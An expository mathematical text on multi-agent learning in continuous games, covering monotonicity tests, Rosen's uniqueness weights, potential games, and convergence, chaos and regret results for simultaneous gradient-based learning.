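Every monotone game is convex, because the diagonal blocks of S are the agents' own curvatures. But a convex game need not be monotone, as Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*. When all losses are quadratic, J is constant and one eigenvalue calculation determines whether the game is monotone. For polynomial losses, Leon and colleagues prove that checking monotonicity is NP-hard when some agent's loss has degree three or more in its own variables.

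They also give a practical partial test. The game is monotone if the polynomial yᵀS(x)y is never negative for any x in X and any unit vector y. A computer can try to prove this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares plus extra terms for the constraints that define X. Allowing higher-degree terms makes the search more powerful but requires more computation. For almost every monotone game, the search succeeds at some finite degree, although nobody knows in advance how high that degree will be.

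### Shared descent and rotation

The two parts of J affect learning differently. If two copies of a game start at slightly different points and all agents move continuously against their gradients, S determines whether the copies move closer together or further apart, while A only rotates the difference between them.

In the game ℓ₁ = x₁x₂ and ℓ₂ = −x₁x₂, S is zero. The joint gradient (x₂, −x₁) is always perpendicular to the line from the origin to (x₁, x₂), so the agents circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Letcher and colleagues call games with S = 0 Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. In these games ½‖F‖² stays constant during the motion, as energy does in a frictionless system, because its gradient JᵀF is perpendicular to F when J is antisymmetric. If A = 0 instead, F is the gradient of a single function, and the game is a potential game.

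Every game with quadratic losses is the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game, but this is not true of all games, as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) explains that the split can fail because A(x) need not be the Jacobian of any function. With one variable per learner, A has a single independent entry, ½(∂F₁/∂x₂ − ∂F₂/∂x₁), and the split works only if this entry is the same at every point. If ℓ₁ = ½x₁² + ½x₁x₂² and ℓ₂ = ½x₂², the entry is ½x₂, so the game has no such split. Zhou and colleagues instead split F into a gradient and a remainder orthogonal to all gradients.

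### Rosen's weights

Multiplying an agent's loss by a positive number does not change its best responses, so it cannot change the equilibria when each agent has its own strategy set. It does change F, however, and a game that fails the monotonicity test may pass after rescaling. Rosen's uniqueness theorem of 1965 uses this freedom. Choose a positive weight rᵢ for each agent and let Fᵣ(x) = (r₁∇₁ℓ₁(x), …, rₙ∇ₙℓₙ(x)). The game is diagonally strictly convex if, for some choice of weights,

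⟨Fᵣ(x) − Fᵣ(y), x − y⟩ > 0 whenever x ≠ y

The uniqueness proof above then works with Fᵣ in place of F. Rosen, who worked with payoffs, called the condition diagonal strict concavity. It holds if the symmetric part of the Jacobian of Fᵣ is positive definite everywhere. If an equilibrium exists, the proof does not need bounded strategy sets, as Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) observe in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*.

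For the two learners, take weights 1 and r. The symmetric part is positive definite when

(a + rb)² < 4r

A suitable r exists exactly when ab < 1. The left side is at least 4rab, so no r works if ab ≥ 1. If ab < 1 and a and b have the same sign, r = a/b works. If they have opposite signs, r = −a/b makes the left side zero. If b is zero, any large enough r works, and if a is zero, any small enough r works.

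With a = 4 and b = −½, a + b is 3.5, so the plain test fails. But ab is −2, and weighting learner 2's loss by 8 makes the off-diagonal entries of the symmetric part zero, leaving 1 and 8 on its diagonal. The plain test failed because the two losses were on different scales, not because the coupling was strong. The only equilibrium is (−1, ½).

When agents share a constraint, the choice of weights affects which equilibrium is selected. The earlier budget example, where x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1, has many equilibria. Equal weights select (½, ½), while weights 3 and 1 select (¾, ¼). Rosen's theorem then guarantees a unique normalized equilibrium for each choice of weights, but not a unique equilibrium overall.

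### Three equilibria with strongly convex losses

Now let a = b = 2. Each loss is still a parabola in the learner's own variable, with curvature 1, but the game has three equilibria, at (1/3, 1/3), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). At (2, −2), learner 1's loss has its unconstrained minimum at 1 − 2·(−2) = 5, so its best allowed choice is the upper bound, 2. Learner 2's loss has its unconstrained minimum at 1 − 2·2 = −3, so its best allowed choice is the lower bound, −2.

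If x₂ rises by a small amount, learner 1's best response changes by −a times that amount, and learner 2's best response then changes by ab times the original amount. When ab is 4, a small departure from (1/3, 1/3) grows until the learners reach a corner. When ab is below 1, learner 2's resulting best response always rises more slowly than x₂, so the two can be equal at only one value of x₂.

The learners' losses also differ across the equilibria. Each learner's loss is 4/9 at (1/3, 1/3). At (2, −2), learner 1 has a loss of −7.5 and learner 2 a loss of −3.5, and at (−2, 2) these values swap. Both learners have a lower loss at either corner than at (1/3, 1/3), but (2, −2) is better for learner 1 and (−2, 2) is better for learner 2.

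Rosen's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. For example, when a = 4 and b = ½, (−2, 2) is the only equilibrium in the square although ab = 2, because the bounds rule out the others.

At the boundary, a = b = 1, every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 within the square is an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues give an example in which risk aversion moves a game to this boundary. Two agents have random losses, and the randomness affects how strongly they interact. If the agents minimise their average losses, the game is equivalent, after rescaling, to the two-learner example with a = b = 5/6, which has a unique equilibrium. If each instead minimises the average of the worst half of its possible losses, a and b rise to 1, and the game has infinitely many equilibria. This calculation assumes that both choices are non-negative. Risk aversion does not remove strong monotonicity if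 the random part of each agent's loss does not depend on the other agents' actions.

### Potential games

Monderer and Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is a function P such that, for every agent i and any strategies xᵢ and yᵢ,

ℓᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − ℓᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = P(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Whenever one agent moves alone, its loss and P change by the same amount. For differentiable losses, this means that F is the gradient of P, which in the two-learner example requires a = b. The potential is then

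P = ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₂ − 1)² + a·x₁x₂

The definition implies that the equilibria are the points where no agent can lower P alone. Any minimum of P over X is therefore an equilibrium, even if the losses are not convex. But an equilibrium need not minimise P, as Tatarenko and Kamgarpour note. With a = b = 2, P is −3 at the two corner equilibria and 2/3 at the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3). If the learners move together from (1/3, 1/3) to (1/3 + t, 1/3 − t), P falls to 2/3 − t², although neither could lower it alone.

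A potential game is monotone exactly when P is convex. In that case, the variational inequality is the condition for minimising P, so every equilibrium is a minimiser, and there is only one if P is strictly convex. The example with a = ½ and b = −½ shows that a game can be strongly monotone without having a potential, and the example with a = b = 2 shows that a game can have a potential without being monotone.

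The potential generally differs from the social cost. With a = b, the interaction term a·x₁x₂ appears once in P but twice in the social cost, because it is part of both learners' losses. Sakos gives a market example: two firms produce q₁ and q₂ units at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 14 − q₁ − q₂. This is the two-learner example with a = b = ½ in different units. The potential is lowest at the equilibrium, (4, 4), where each firm earns 16. Their joint profit is highest when they produce 6 units in total, which earns each firm 18 if they split production equally.

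The gap can be arbitrarily large. If we add 10x₂ to learner 1's loss, that learner's gradient, the potential and the equilibria stay the same, because learner 1 cannot influence the term. But a small x₂ now makes the social cost much lower. Zhou and colleagues call such terms non-strategic. A potential can exist even when the social cost is constant. If ℓ₁ = x₁² − x₂² and ℓ₂ = x₂² − x₁², the losses always sum to zero, but P = x₁² + x₂² is a potential. When all learners have the same loss, that loss is a potential, and minimising it also minimises the social cost.

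### Structures that guarantee monotonicity

Two-player zero-sum games are the standard example of monotone games. Let ℓ₁ = f and ℓ₂ = −f, where f is convex in x₁ and concave in x₂. The off-diagonal blocks of J have opposite signs and cancel in S, leaving only each player's own curvature. In rock-paper-scissors with randomised play, both curvatures are zero, so the game is monotone but not strongly monotone. Sakos shows that adding ½μ‖xᵢ‖² to each player's loss makes the game strongly monotone, although in other games this can move the equilibrium.

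With three or more players, zero total loss does not guarantee that a game is monotone. As Letcher and colleagues point out, any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others'. If this player has no choices to make, the game with a = b = 2 keeps its three equilibria. A network of convex-concave zero-sum games is still monotone. Each agent plays one such game against each of its neighbours, using the same strategy in all of them, and its loss is the sum of the results. The off-diagonal blocks of J then cancel for each pair of neighbours.

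A similar cancellation occurs outside zero-sum games. Suppose that each loss is convex in the agent's own variables and concave in everyone else's together, and that the social cost is jointly convex. J + Jᵀ is then the sum of the following positive semidefinite matrices:

- the second derivatives of the social cost
- each loss's curvature in the agent's own variables
- minus each loss's curvature in the other agents' variables.

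Arrow and Hurwicz studied learning in games with this pattern of convexity in 1960, and *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) relates the strict version to Rosen's condition.

The Kelly auction fits this pattern if we divide each bidder's loss by gᵢ, its value per unit. When the barrier to entry c is positive, each loss also has positive curvature in the bidder's own bid, so the weighted test succeeds and the equilibrium is unique. Altman and colleagues show that for two bidders with c = 0, no choice of weights passes the Jacobian test. A bidder whose rival bids nothing already receives the whole resource, so raising its bid only increases its payment, and its loss has no curvature. They prove that the equilibrium is still unique using a more general condition that rescales the bids by a function of all of them.

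Weak coupling also guarantees monotonicity. For learners with one parameter each, S is positive definite if every diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In games where models influence the data on which others train, this condition limits how strongly the models can affect the data.

Whether a game is strongly monotone can depend on the number of learners and the sign of their effects on one another. Suppose n learners each have curvature 1, and each learner's slope changes at rate ε with every other learner's parameter. The eigenvalues of S are then 1 − ε and 1 + (n − 1)ε. If ε is 0.1, an increase in one learner's parameter pushes the others down, and the game is strongly monotone for any number of learners. If ε is −0.1, an increase in one parameter pushes the others up, and strong monotonicity fails with 11 or more learners.

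## What happens when every agent follows its own gradient

Even when a game has a unique equilibrium, the agents may not reach it through training. In the simplest training rule, all agents step against the gradients of their own losses at the same time, with the same step size η. This is simultaneous gradient descent:

x ← x − ηF(x)

If a step would take an agent outside its strategy set, the agent moves to the nearest point of the set instead, an operation called projection. In a convex game, the joint strategies that this update leaves unchanged are exactly the Nash equilibria. Whether play approaches them depends on the Jacobian and η.

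### Eigenvalues and the step size

Near an equilibrium x⋆ in the interior of the strategy sets, F(x) is approximately J(x − x⋆), where J is the Jacobian at x⋆. The approximation is exact if the losses are quadratic. One step therefore multiplies the deviation x − x⋆ by the matrix I − ηJ. If λ is an eigenvalue of J, then 1 − ηλ is an eigenvalue of I − ηJ, and play converges from nearby if |1 − ηλ| < 1 for every λ. This is equivalent to

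η < 2·Re(λ)/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ

Play converges with a small enough step if every eigenvalue has a positive real part. The imaginary parts measure how fast play rotates, and large ones require smaller steps.

In the two-learner example, the eigenvalues are 1 ± √(ab). Their real parts are positive exactly when ab < 1, which is also when Rosen's weights exist. When a = 3 and b = −3, the equilibrium is (−0.2, 0.4), the eigenvalues are 1 ± 3i, and each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √((1 − η)² + 9η²).

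- At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.949. The learners spiral inwards and need 132 steps to reduce the distance a thousandfold.
- At η = 0.2 the factor is exactly 1. If the learners start within 1.6 of the equilibrium, they move about 37° around a circle at each step and stay on it for ever.
- At η = 0.3 the factor is 1.140. The learners spiral outwards until they reach the edge of the square. Projection keeps them inside it, but they cannot settle, because the only point that the update leaves unchanged repels them.

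Among fixed step sizes, 0.1 converges fastest here. If learner 2 stayed fixed, learner 1 would be minimizing a parabola with curvature 1, and gradient descent would converge for any step size below 2. When both learn, the limit is 0.2, so a learner that tuned its step size while the other stayed fixed could choose one up to ten times too large.

A similar calculation covers every strongly monotone game whose joint gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some constant L. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

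‖x − x⋆ − η(F(x) − F(x⋆))‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)·‖x − x⋆‖²

Projection never moves two points further apart, so the bound also holds with constraints. With η = μ/L², each step multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − μ²/L²). In the example, μ is 1 and L is √10, so the bound is 0.949, exactly the factor found above. Convergence by a constant factor per step is called linear or geometric.

### Circling an equilibrium and leaving one

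If we remove the quadratic terms from the example, the losses are ℓ₁ = 3x₁x₂ and ℓ₂ = −3x₁x₂, and the eigenvalues are ±3i. Each step now multiplies the distance to the origin by √(1 + 9η²), which is more than 1 for every positive η. Letcher and colleagues give the same calculation for the losses ±xy. The joint gradient is perpendicular to the line from the origin, so each step follows a tangent and ends outside the circle it started on. Using smaller steps, or shrinking them over time, slows the spiral but does not reverse it, because every step still increases the distance.

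Bounded strategy sets stop the outward movement but do not make play converge. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) reports experiments with projected gradient descent in a four-move version of rock-paper-scissors. With step size η = 10, play jumps from a mixed strategy to a pure one in the first step, then cycles among pure strategies. With η = 0.3, play is less regular at first, but it also eventually reaches the boundary and stays there.

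When a = b = 2, the learners move away from the interior equilibrium without rotating around it. The eigenvalues of J are 3, in the direction (1, 1), and −1, in the direction (1, −1). At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the gap between x₁ + x₂ and its equilibrium value of 2/3 by 0.7, and multiplies the difference x₁ − x₂ by 1.1. Learners that start with x₁ > x₂ end at the corner (2, −2), and those that start with x₁ < x₂ end at (−2, 2). They reach (1/3, 1/3) only if they start exactly equal. If they start near that point with a difference of 0.01, one learner reaches the edge of the square after about 61 steps.

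Both learners benefit from leaving the interior equilibrium, because their losses are lower at either corner, but a tiny difference at the start determines which learner ends up with the lower loss. Letcher and colleagues use the earlier game, in which both agents have the loss xy, to argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for learning when some equilibria are saddle points.

### Looking one step ahead

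The rotation in the game with losses ±3x₁x₂ would die out if the agents could use the gradient at the point where they are about to arrive:

x_new = x − ηF(x_new)

This is an implicit, or proximal, step. In the rotating game, it divides the distance to equilibrium by √(1 + 9η²), the same factor by which a plain step multiplies it. However, x_new appears on both sides of the update, so the agents would have to solve an equation involving everyone's losses before moving.

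The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, replaces the unknown point with an estimate. The agents take a trial step, measure their gradients there, return to where they started, and use the new gradients for the real step:

x′ = x − ηF(x), then x_new = x − ηF(x′)

Suppose the agents in the rotating game are at (1, 0) and η = 0.2. There F is (0, −3), so a plain step leads to (1, 0.6), at a distance of 1.17 from the origin. At that trial point F is (1.8, −3). Subtracting 0.2 times this from (1, 0) gives (0.64, 0.6), at a distance of 0.88. The gradient at the trial point has turned with the rotation and now partly points away from the origin, so a step against it brings the agents closer. When F(x) = Jx, we can write the full update as

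x_new = x − ηJx + η²J²x

For this rotation J² = −9I, so the last term is an inward pull of 9η²x. Both this pull and the outward drift of plain descent are second order in η, and the net movement is inward when η is below 1/3.

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, one of them at a joint strategy that serves only as a trial. The optimistic gradient method, due to Popov in 1980, saves the extra gradient by using the previous one to predict the next. If the agents play x_t at step t and no constraint binds, the rule is

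x_{t+1} = x_t − ηF(x_t) − η(F(x_t) − F(x_{t−1}))

The last term uses the gradient's change in the previous step as an estimate of its next change. The table below gives the factor by which each method multiplies the distance to equilibrium per step in the long run, when a = 3 and b = −3.

| Step size η | Plain descent | Extragradient | Optimistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.854 | 0.850 |
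| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.140 | 0.361 | 1.677 |

At η = 0.2, extragradient shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.6 per step, while plain descent makes no progress. Each extragradient step uses two gradients, so the factor per gradient is 0.775, which is much better than the 0.949 of plain descent at its best step size. At η = 0.1, the optimistic method does slightly better than extragradient with half as many gradients, but it fails at larger step sizes.

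Hsieh and colleagues show that such failures can be hard to notice. They run the optimistic method on the losses ±xy with both variables in [−4, 8]. It converges for η below 1/√3 (about 0.577). At η = 0.7 it does not converge, but the average of the strategies settles at a point that is not an equilibrium, so someone who monitored only the average might think training had succeeded. They propose rules in which each agent adjusts its step size using only the gradients it has received. If all agents follow one of these rules, play converges to equilibrium in every monotone game that meets their smoothness assumptions, and no agent needs to know L.

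Agents can also predict each other's steps directly. In LookAhead, a rule that Letcher and colleagues analyse, each agent computes its gradient as if its opponents had already taken their next plain steps. With a = 3, b = −3 and η = 0.2, LookAhead shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.651 per step. They prove that LookAhead converges to any equilibrium where J is invertible and the symmetric part of J has no negative eigenvalue, if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. This holds even if the losses are not convex. However, each agent needs to know its opponents' gradients, which competitors may not reveal.

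In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent also considers how its own parameters will influence the opponent's next step, and tries to steer that step. Letcher and colleagues show how this can backfire when ℓ₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁ and ℓ₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₂, a convex and monotone game whose equilibria are the points with x₁ + x₂ = 1. Each agent increases its variable, expecting the other to decrease its own, but neither does. If η = 0.1 and the agents start with equal values, the sum settles at 4/3, and each agent's loss is 4/9 instead of the 0 at the equal equilibrium (½, ½).

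### How fast the last iterate converges

Theorems about the last iterate concern the strategies that agents play at step T. Many learning rules have guarantees only for the average of all the strategies so far, and in a rotating game that average can approach the equilibrium while the strategies themselves circle it. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is also unclear how to average strategies represented by neural networks.

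In a game that is monotone but not strongly monotone, the distance to a particular equilibrium can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so researchers usually measure progress by the gap:

gap(x) = the largest value of ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ over all y in X

The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In a convex game, it is at least as large as the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. In strongly monotone games with a Lipschitz joint gradient, plain descent converges at the linear rate derived above, and extragradient and optimistic methods also converge linearly.

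Without strong monotonicity, plain descent may not converge. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, prove that with a constant step size, extragradient and optimistic gradient descent-ascent both bring the gap to at most a constant times 1/√T after T steps. The result covers every monotone game with a Lipschitz joint gradient and any convex strategy sets. It matches an earlier lower bound, so no better general rate is possible for these methods. Because the gap can rise temporarily, the proof for extragradient tracks the tangent residual, which is the length of F after removing any part that only pushes against the boundary. Their first proof that this quantity never rises was found by computer search and involved a polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables.

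Extragradient converges linearly in any one game with losses ±σx₁x₂, but no single linear factor works for all such games. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − η²σ², so convergence is slow when σ is small. If σ = 1/(η√T), the distance falls by only about 40% in T steps, and the gradient is still of order 1/√T. A large game can contain fast and slow rotations together, which is why the general rate is 1/√T even though the earlier examples converged linearly.

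Anchoring improves the rate to 1/T by pulling the agents back towards their starting point with a force that fades over time. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (Cai and Zheng, 2023) combines anchoring with the optimistic method by adding (x₁ − x_t)/(t + 1) to each update at step t, where x₁ now stands for the initial joint strategy. This has the same effect as adding a strongly convex term to every agent's loss and gradually removing it. The term must fade slowly enough to damp the rotation, but quickly enough that it doesn't keep the agents away from the equilibrium. No method that uses only gradients can improve on 1/T for all monotone games.

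*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to turn a guarantee for the average iterate into one for the last iterate when each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of the others. Every player runs an ordinary learning rule in the background but plays the running average of its outputs. Because payoffs are linear, each player can use two successive observations to work out what feedback the background rule would have received. For two-player zero-sum games with d moves per player, this gives a rate of (log d)/T, whereas the constants in earlier 1/T results grew as a power of d.

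### Noisy gradients

Agents that train on random samples of data see only estimates of their gradients. With a constant step size, strong monotonicity pulls play towards the equilibrium while the noise pushes it away, so play eventually fluctuates around the equilibrium. If the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/t, the noise averages out. Jordan and colleagues note that in strongly monotone games, the expected squared distance to equilibrium then falls at a rate of 1/T, which is the best possible rate. The distance itself therefore falls at about 1/√T.

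The usual step sizes depend on μ, which no single agent is likely to know because it describes the whole game. Jordan and colleagues give a version of gradient descent that does not need μ and is slower only by a factor of log³T. In one of their examples, retailers decide how much to stock. A retailer that runs out never learns how many sales it lost, but it can still compute a noisy gradient.

Co-coercivity is a less restrictive condition. It requires ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ c‖F(x) − F(y)‖² for some c > 0, which holds, for example, if the game has a convex potential with a Lipschitz gradient. The condition rules out pure rotation, where the left side is zero although F changes. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) proves bounds for plain noisy gradient descent in these games without assuming, as earlier work did, that the noise dies away.

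*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) gives the best result for monotone games in general as of September 2026. Its method is plain noisy gradient descent plus an anchor, which pulls towards the starting point. At step t, the pull has weight 2/(t + 2) and the step size is proportional to (t + 2)^(−3/4). The expected gap falls as t^(−1/4), so dividing it by 10 takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

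This rate is anytime, meaning that it holds at every step, so the agents do not have to decide in advance how long to train. Earlier in 2026, two groups had reached T^(−1/4) for a training length T fixed beforehand, but only t^(−1/5) when the length was not fixed. Kim and Alacaoglu removed this difference by comparing the noisy sequence with a noiseless one with the same starting point and step sizes. They show that the noiseless sequence approaches equilibrium and that the noisy one stays close to it on average.

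They also reach t^(−1/2) using two gradient samples per step. This requires an agent to evaluate the same random sample at two different joint strategies, which is possible in a simulation but not when agents learn only from what they have just played. In *Learning in Games with Lossy Feedback*, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) study agents whose gradients are sometimes lost, possibly at different times for different agents. They prove that a reweighted form of gradient descent still converges with probability 1 in variationally stable games, meaning games where moving against F brings play closer to the equilibria.

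### Agents that see only their own loss

A firm may know its profit without knowing how that profit would change if it produced slightly more. Such an agent can estimate its gradient by making small random changes to its strategy and recording the resulting losses. The estimate is noisy, and the random changes keep play away from equilibrium. For strongly monotone games, *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin and Zhou, 2021) gives an algorithm whose last iterate converges at a rate of about n/√T, where n is the dimension of the problem and T is the number of rounds.

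In zero-sum matrix games where players see only the loss from the moves they drew, Fiegel and colleagues prove that it is harder to make the players' current strategies (the last iterate) converge than their average over time. After T rounds, the average can approach equilibrium at a rate of T^(−1/2), but if the players do not see each other's moves, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than T^(−1/4) for the last iterate when large errors must be rare.

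The proof uses two-move games in which the column player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability ½. Against that strategy both rows have the same expected loss, so the row player learns nothing about which version of the game it is in. If two versions' payoffs differ by ε and the column player is δ away from ½, the row player sees a difference of order δε. To tell the versions apart, it needs the sum of (δε)² over all rounds to reach some constant. The column player must also converge, so δ has to shrink. If δ shrinks like t^(−1/4), the sum of δ² over T rounds grows only like √T, and the smallest detectable ε is about T^(−1/4), compared with about T^(−1/2) if δ could stay large.

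If only the expected gap matters, the corresponding limit is T^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that reach both limits, up to logarithmic factors. In one of them, the players all explore in the same rounds, which become rarer over time, and play their current best estimate in the rest. They coordinate by sharing a single random number at the start.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate from matrix games to bilinear zero-sum games on general convex sets. Players who can see their opponents' moves can estimate the payoff matrix directly, which largely removes the conflict between learning and converging. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that the last iterate then converges at rate t^(−1/2),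 as fast as the average iterate.

### Cycles without monotonicity

Convexity alone does not ensure convergence, even when the equilibrium is unique and the steps are very small. Suppose three learners influence each other in a ring:

ℓ₁ = ½x₁² + 3x₁x₂, ℓ₂ = ½x₂² + 3x₂x₃, ℓ₃ = ½x₃² + 3x₃x₁

All variables lie in [−2, 2]. Each learner's best response is −3 times its neighbour's parameter, clipped to these bounds. Going once around the ring reverses the sign three times, so the composed best response is decreasing and has only one fixed point, the origin. Yet two eigenvalues of J, −0.5 ± 2.6i, have negative real parts, so the learners spiral away from their only equilibrium at every step size. Extragradient also moves away from it at every step size, because it damps rotation but is not designed to reverse a push away from equilibrium.

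In some games without monotonicity, looking ahead is still enough for convergence. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies a class of finite games in which players' interests conflict. Each game in the class has an equilibrium that gives every move positive probability, and when the players are suitably weighted, the joint gradient is everywhere perpendicular to the direction toward that equilibrium. The gradient in the game with losses ±3x₁x₂ is perpendicular in the same way. Rock-paper-scissors is one example of the class, and others have many players and are not monotone.

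Follow-the-regularized-leader is a family of rules in which each player minimises its total past loss plus a penalty that keeps its strategy mixed. Under a mild regularity condition, the optimistic and extragradient versions converge linearly, with an exponent proportional to η². In harmonic games made up of pairwise interactions, the plain version provably moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

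### Chaos from large steps

Gradient steps that are too large can produce chaos even in a monotone game. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, prove this for a form of Cournot competition. Each of n firms produces xᵢ units at a cost of α per unit, and customers always spend 1 in total, so a firm's profit is xᵢ/(x₁ + … + xₙ) − αxᵢ. If all firms start with the same output x and follow their own profit gradients, their outputs stay equal and change according to

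x ← x + η·((n − 1)/(n²x) − α)

The equilibrium output is (n − 1)/(n²α). Cheung and colleagues prove that the dynamics are chaotic, in the sense Li and Yorke defined in 1975, for every step size η ≥ 3(n − 1)/(n²α²). This threshold is roughly 3/(nα²) when there are many firms. The chaotic dynamics have cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but always separate again.

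With two firms and α = 1, the equilibrium output is 0.25 and the proof applies when the step size η is at least 0.75. At η = 0.75, the outputs can cycle through 0.117, 0.970 and 0.413. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a cycle of length three implies chaos. When output is low, the marginal profit is very high, so both firms expand at once and overshoot the equilibrium.

For positive outputs this game is monotone, because its losses have the same pattern of convexity as those of the Kelly auction. If the two firms start near equilibrium with equal outputs, they converge to it for any η below 0.5. The step size therefore causes the chaos. But the range of safe step sizes shrinks as more firms enter the market, and Cheung and colleagues doubt that independent firms would all choose such small steps.

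Proportional response is a different rule, for markets in which each firm is too small to affect prices. Each firm divides its investment among goods in proportion to the revenue each good brought in last time. From any starting point with positive investments, the rule converges to the market equilibrium, which is close to a Nash equilibrium when firms are small.

A convex potential does not prevent chaos either. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes a congestion game in which traffic divides between two unequal links. The equilibrium puts 0.74 of the traffic on one link and minimises a convex potential, but projected gradient descent with step size η = 1 keeps overshooting it chaotically. A step size that decreases as a suitable power of the number of agents, N, would restore fast convergence, but the agents would need to know a great deal about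 the whole system to choose it.

When the losses are not convex, smaller steps and better predictions cannot always help. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies first-order equilibria, the points at which no agent can lower its loss to first order. It constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player controls three numbers between 0 and 1, and the equilibria form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous deterministic rule for this game can both leave every equilibrium fixed and draw play uniformly towards the whole set from everywhere. The proof uses a topological argument like the one described earlier for finite games.

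The theorem covers gradient descent with changing step sizes, as well as extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods. It also covers rules that are random or discontinuous, and rules that converge to one selected point of the set. The result still holds under small changes to the game if the target is the set of approximate first-order equilibria, within a small enough tolerance.

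## What low regret guarantees

Agents that learn together may circle an equilibrium forever or never settle into any pattern. But whatever the other agents do, each agent can keep its total loss not much higher than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If every agent does this, the distribution of their joint play over time approaches a set of outcomes that contains the Nash equilibria but is larger and much easier to reach.

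### Regret and the √T bound

From the viewpoint of one agent, the others' choices in round t turn its loss into a function fₜ of its own strategy alone. If it plays x₁, x₂, … in successive rounds, its regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min over y in X of Σ fₜ(y)

where both sums run over the T rounds and X is the agent's strategy set. The comparison holds the other agents' past choices fixed, although they might have acted differently if the agent had played y throughout. Regret can be negative, because an agent that adapts may do better than any fixed strategy.

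Online gradient descent steps against the latest gradient gₜ, the gradient of fₜ at xₜ, and projects back onto X. Suppose that X has diameter D and that no gradient is longer than G. Projection never increases the distance to a point y of X, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − y‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − y‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − y⟩ + η²G²

Convexity gives fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(y) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − y⟩. If we combine the two inequalities and add them up over all rounds, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving

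Reg(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With η = D/(G√T), the right side is DG√T, so the average regret per round falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Zinkevich published this argument in 2003. It holds wherever the losses come from, even if the other agents are trying to cause regret.

In the two-learner example with a = b = ½, D and G are both 4, so the regret bound is 16√T. This guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 2.56 million rounds. Each loss has curvature 1 in the learner's own variable, so a learner can instead use step size 1/t in round t. A similar proof then bounds regret by 8(1 + log T), which guarantees the same average after about 8,000 rounds.

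Linear losses, such as those of players who randomise over finitely many moves, have no curvature for a learning rule to exploit. Let fₜ(x) be x or −x on [−1, 1], chosen by a fair coin toss in each round. Every learning rule then has an expected loss of zero, while the best endpoint in hindsight gains the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which averages about 0.8√T over T rounds. Regret of order √T is therefore unavoidable against arbitrary losses. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) makes the same point.

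### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint strategies under which, for every agent i and every fixed y in Xᵢ,

E[ℓᵢ(x)] ≤ E[ℓᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ)]

One can imagine a mediator who draws a joint strategy x and tells each agent its part. Before the draw, each agent must either agree to follow its part or commit to a fixed strategy y. Under this condition, no agent prefers the fixed strategy.

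The record of play also defines a distribution over joint strategies, sampled by picking one of the T rounds uniformly at random. Under this distribution, agent i's average gain from committing to its best fixed strategy is exactly its regret divided by T. The record is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, where ε is the largest average regret of any agent. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) states this identity for finite games, but the same argument holds in any convex game. The argument doesn't use convexity, which matters only because it lets agents keep their regret low.

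If every agent uses online gradient descent, the record reaches accuracy ε within (DG/ε)² rounds. By contrast, approximating a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

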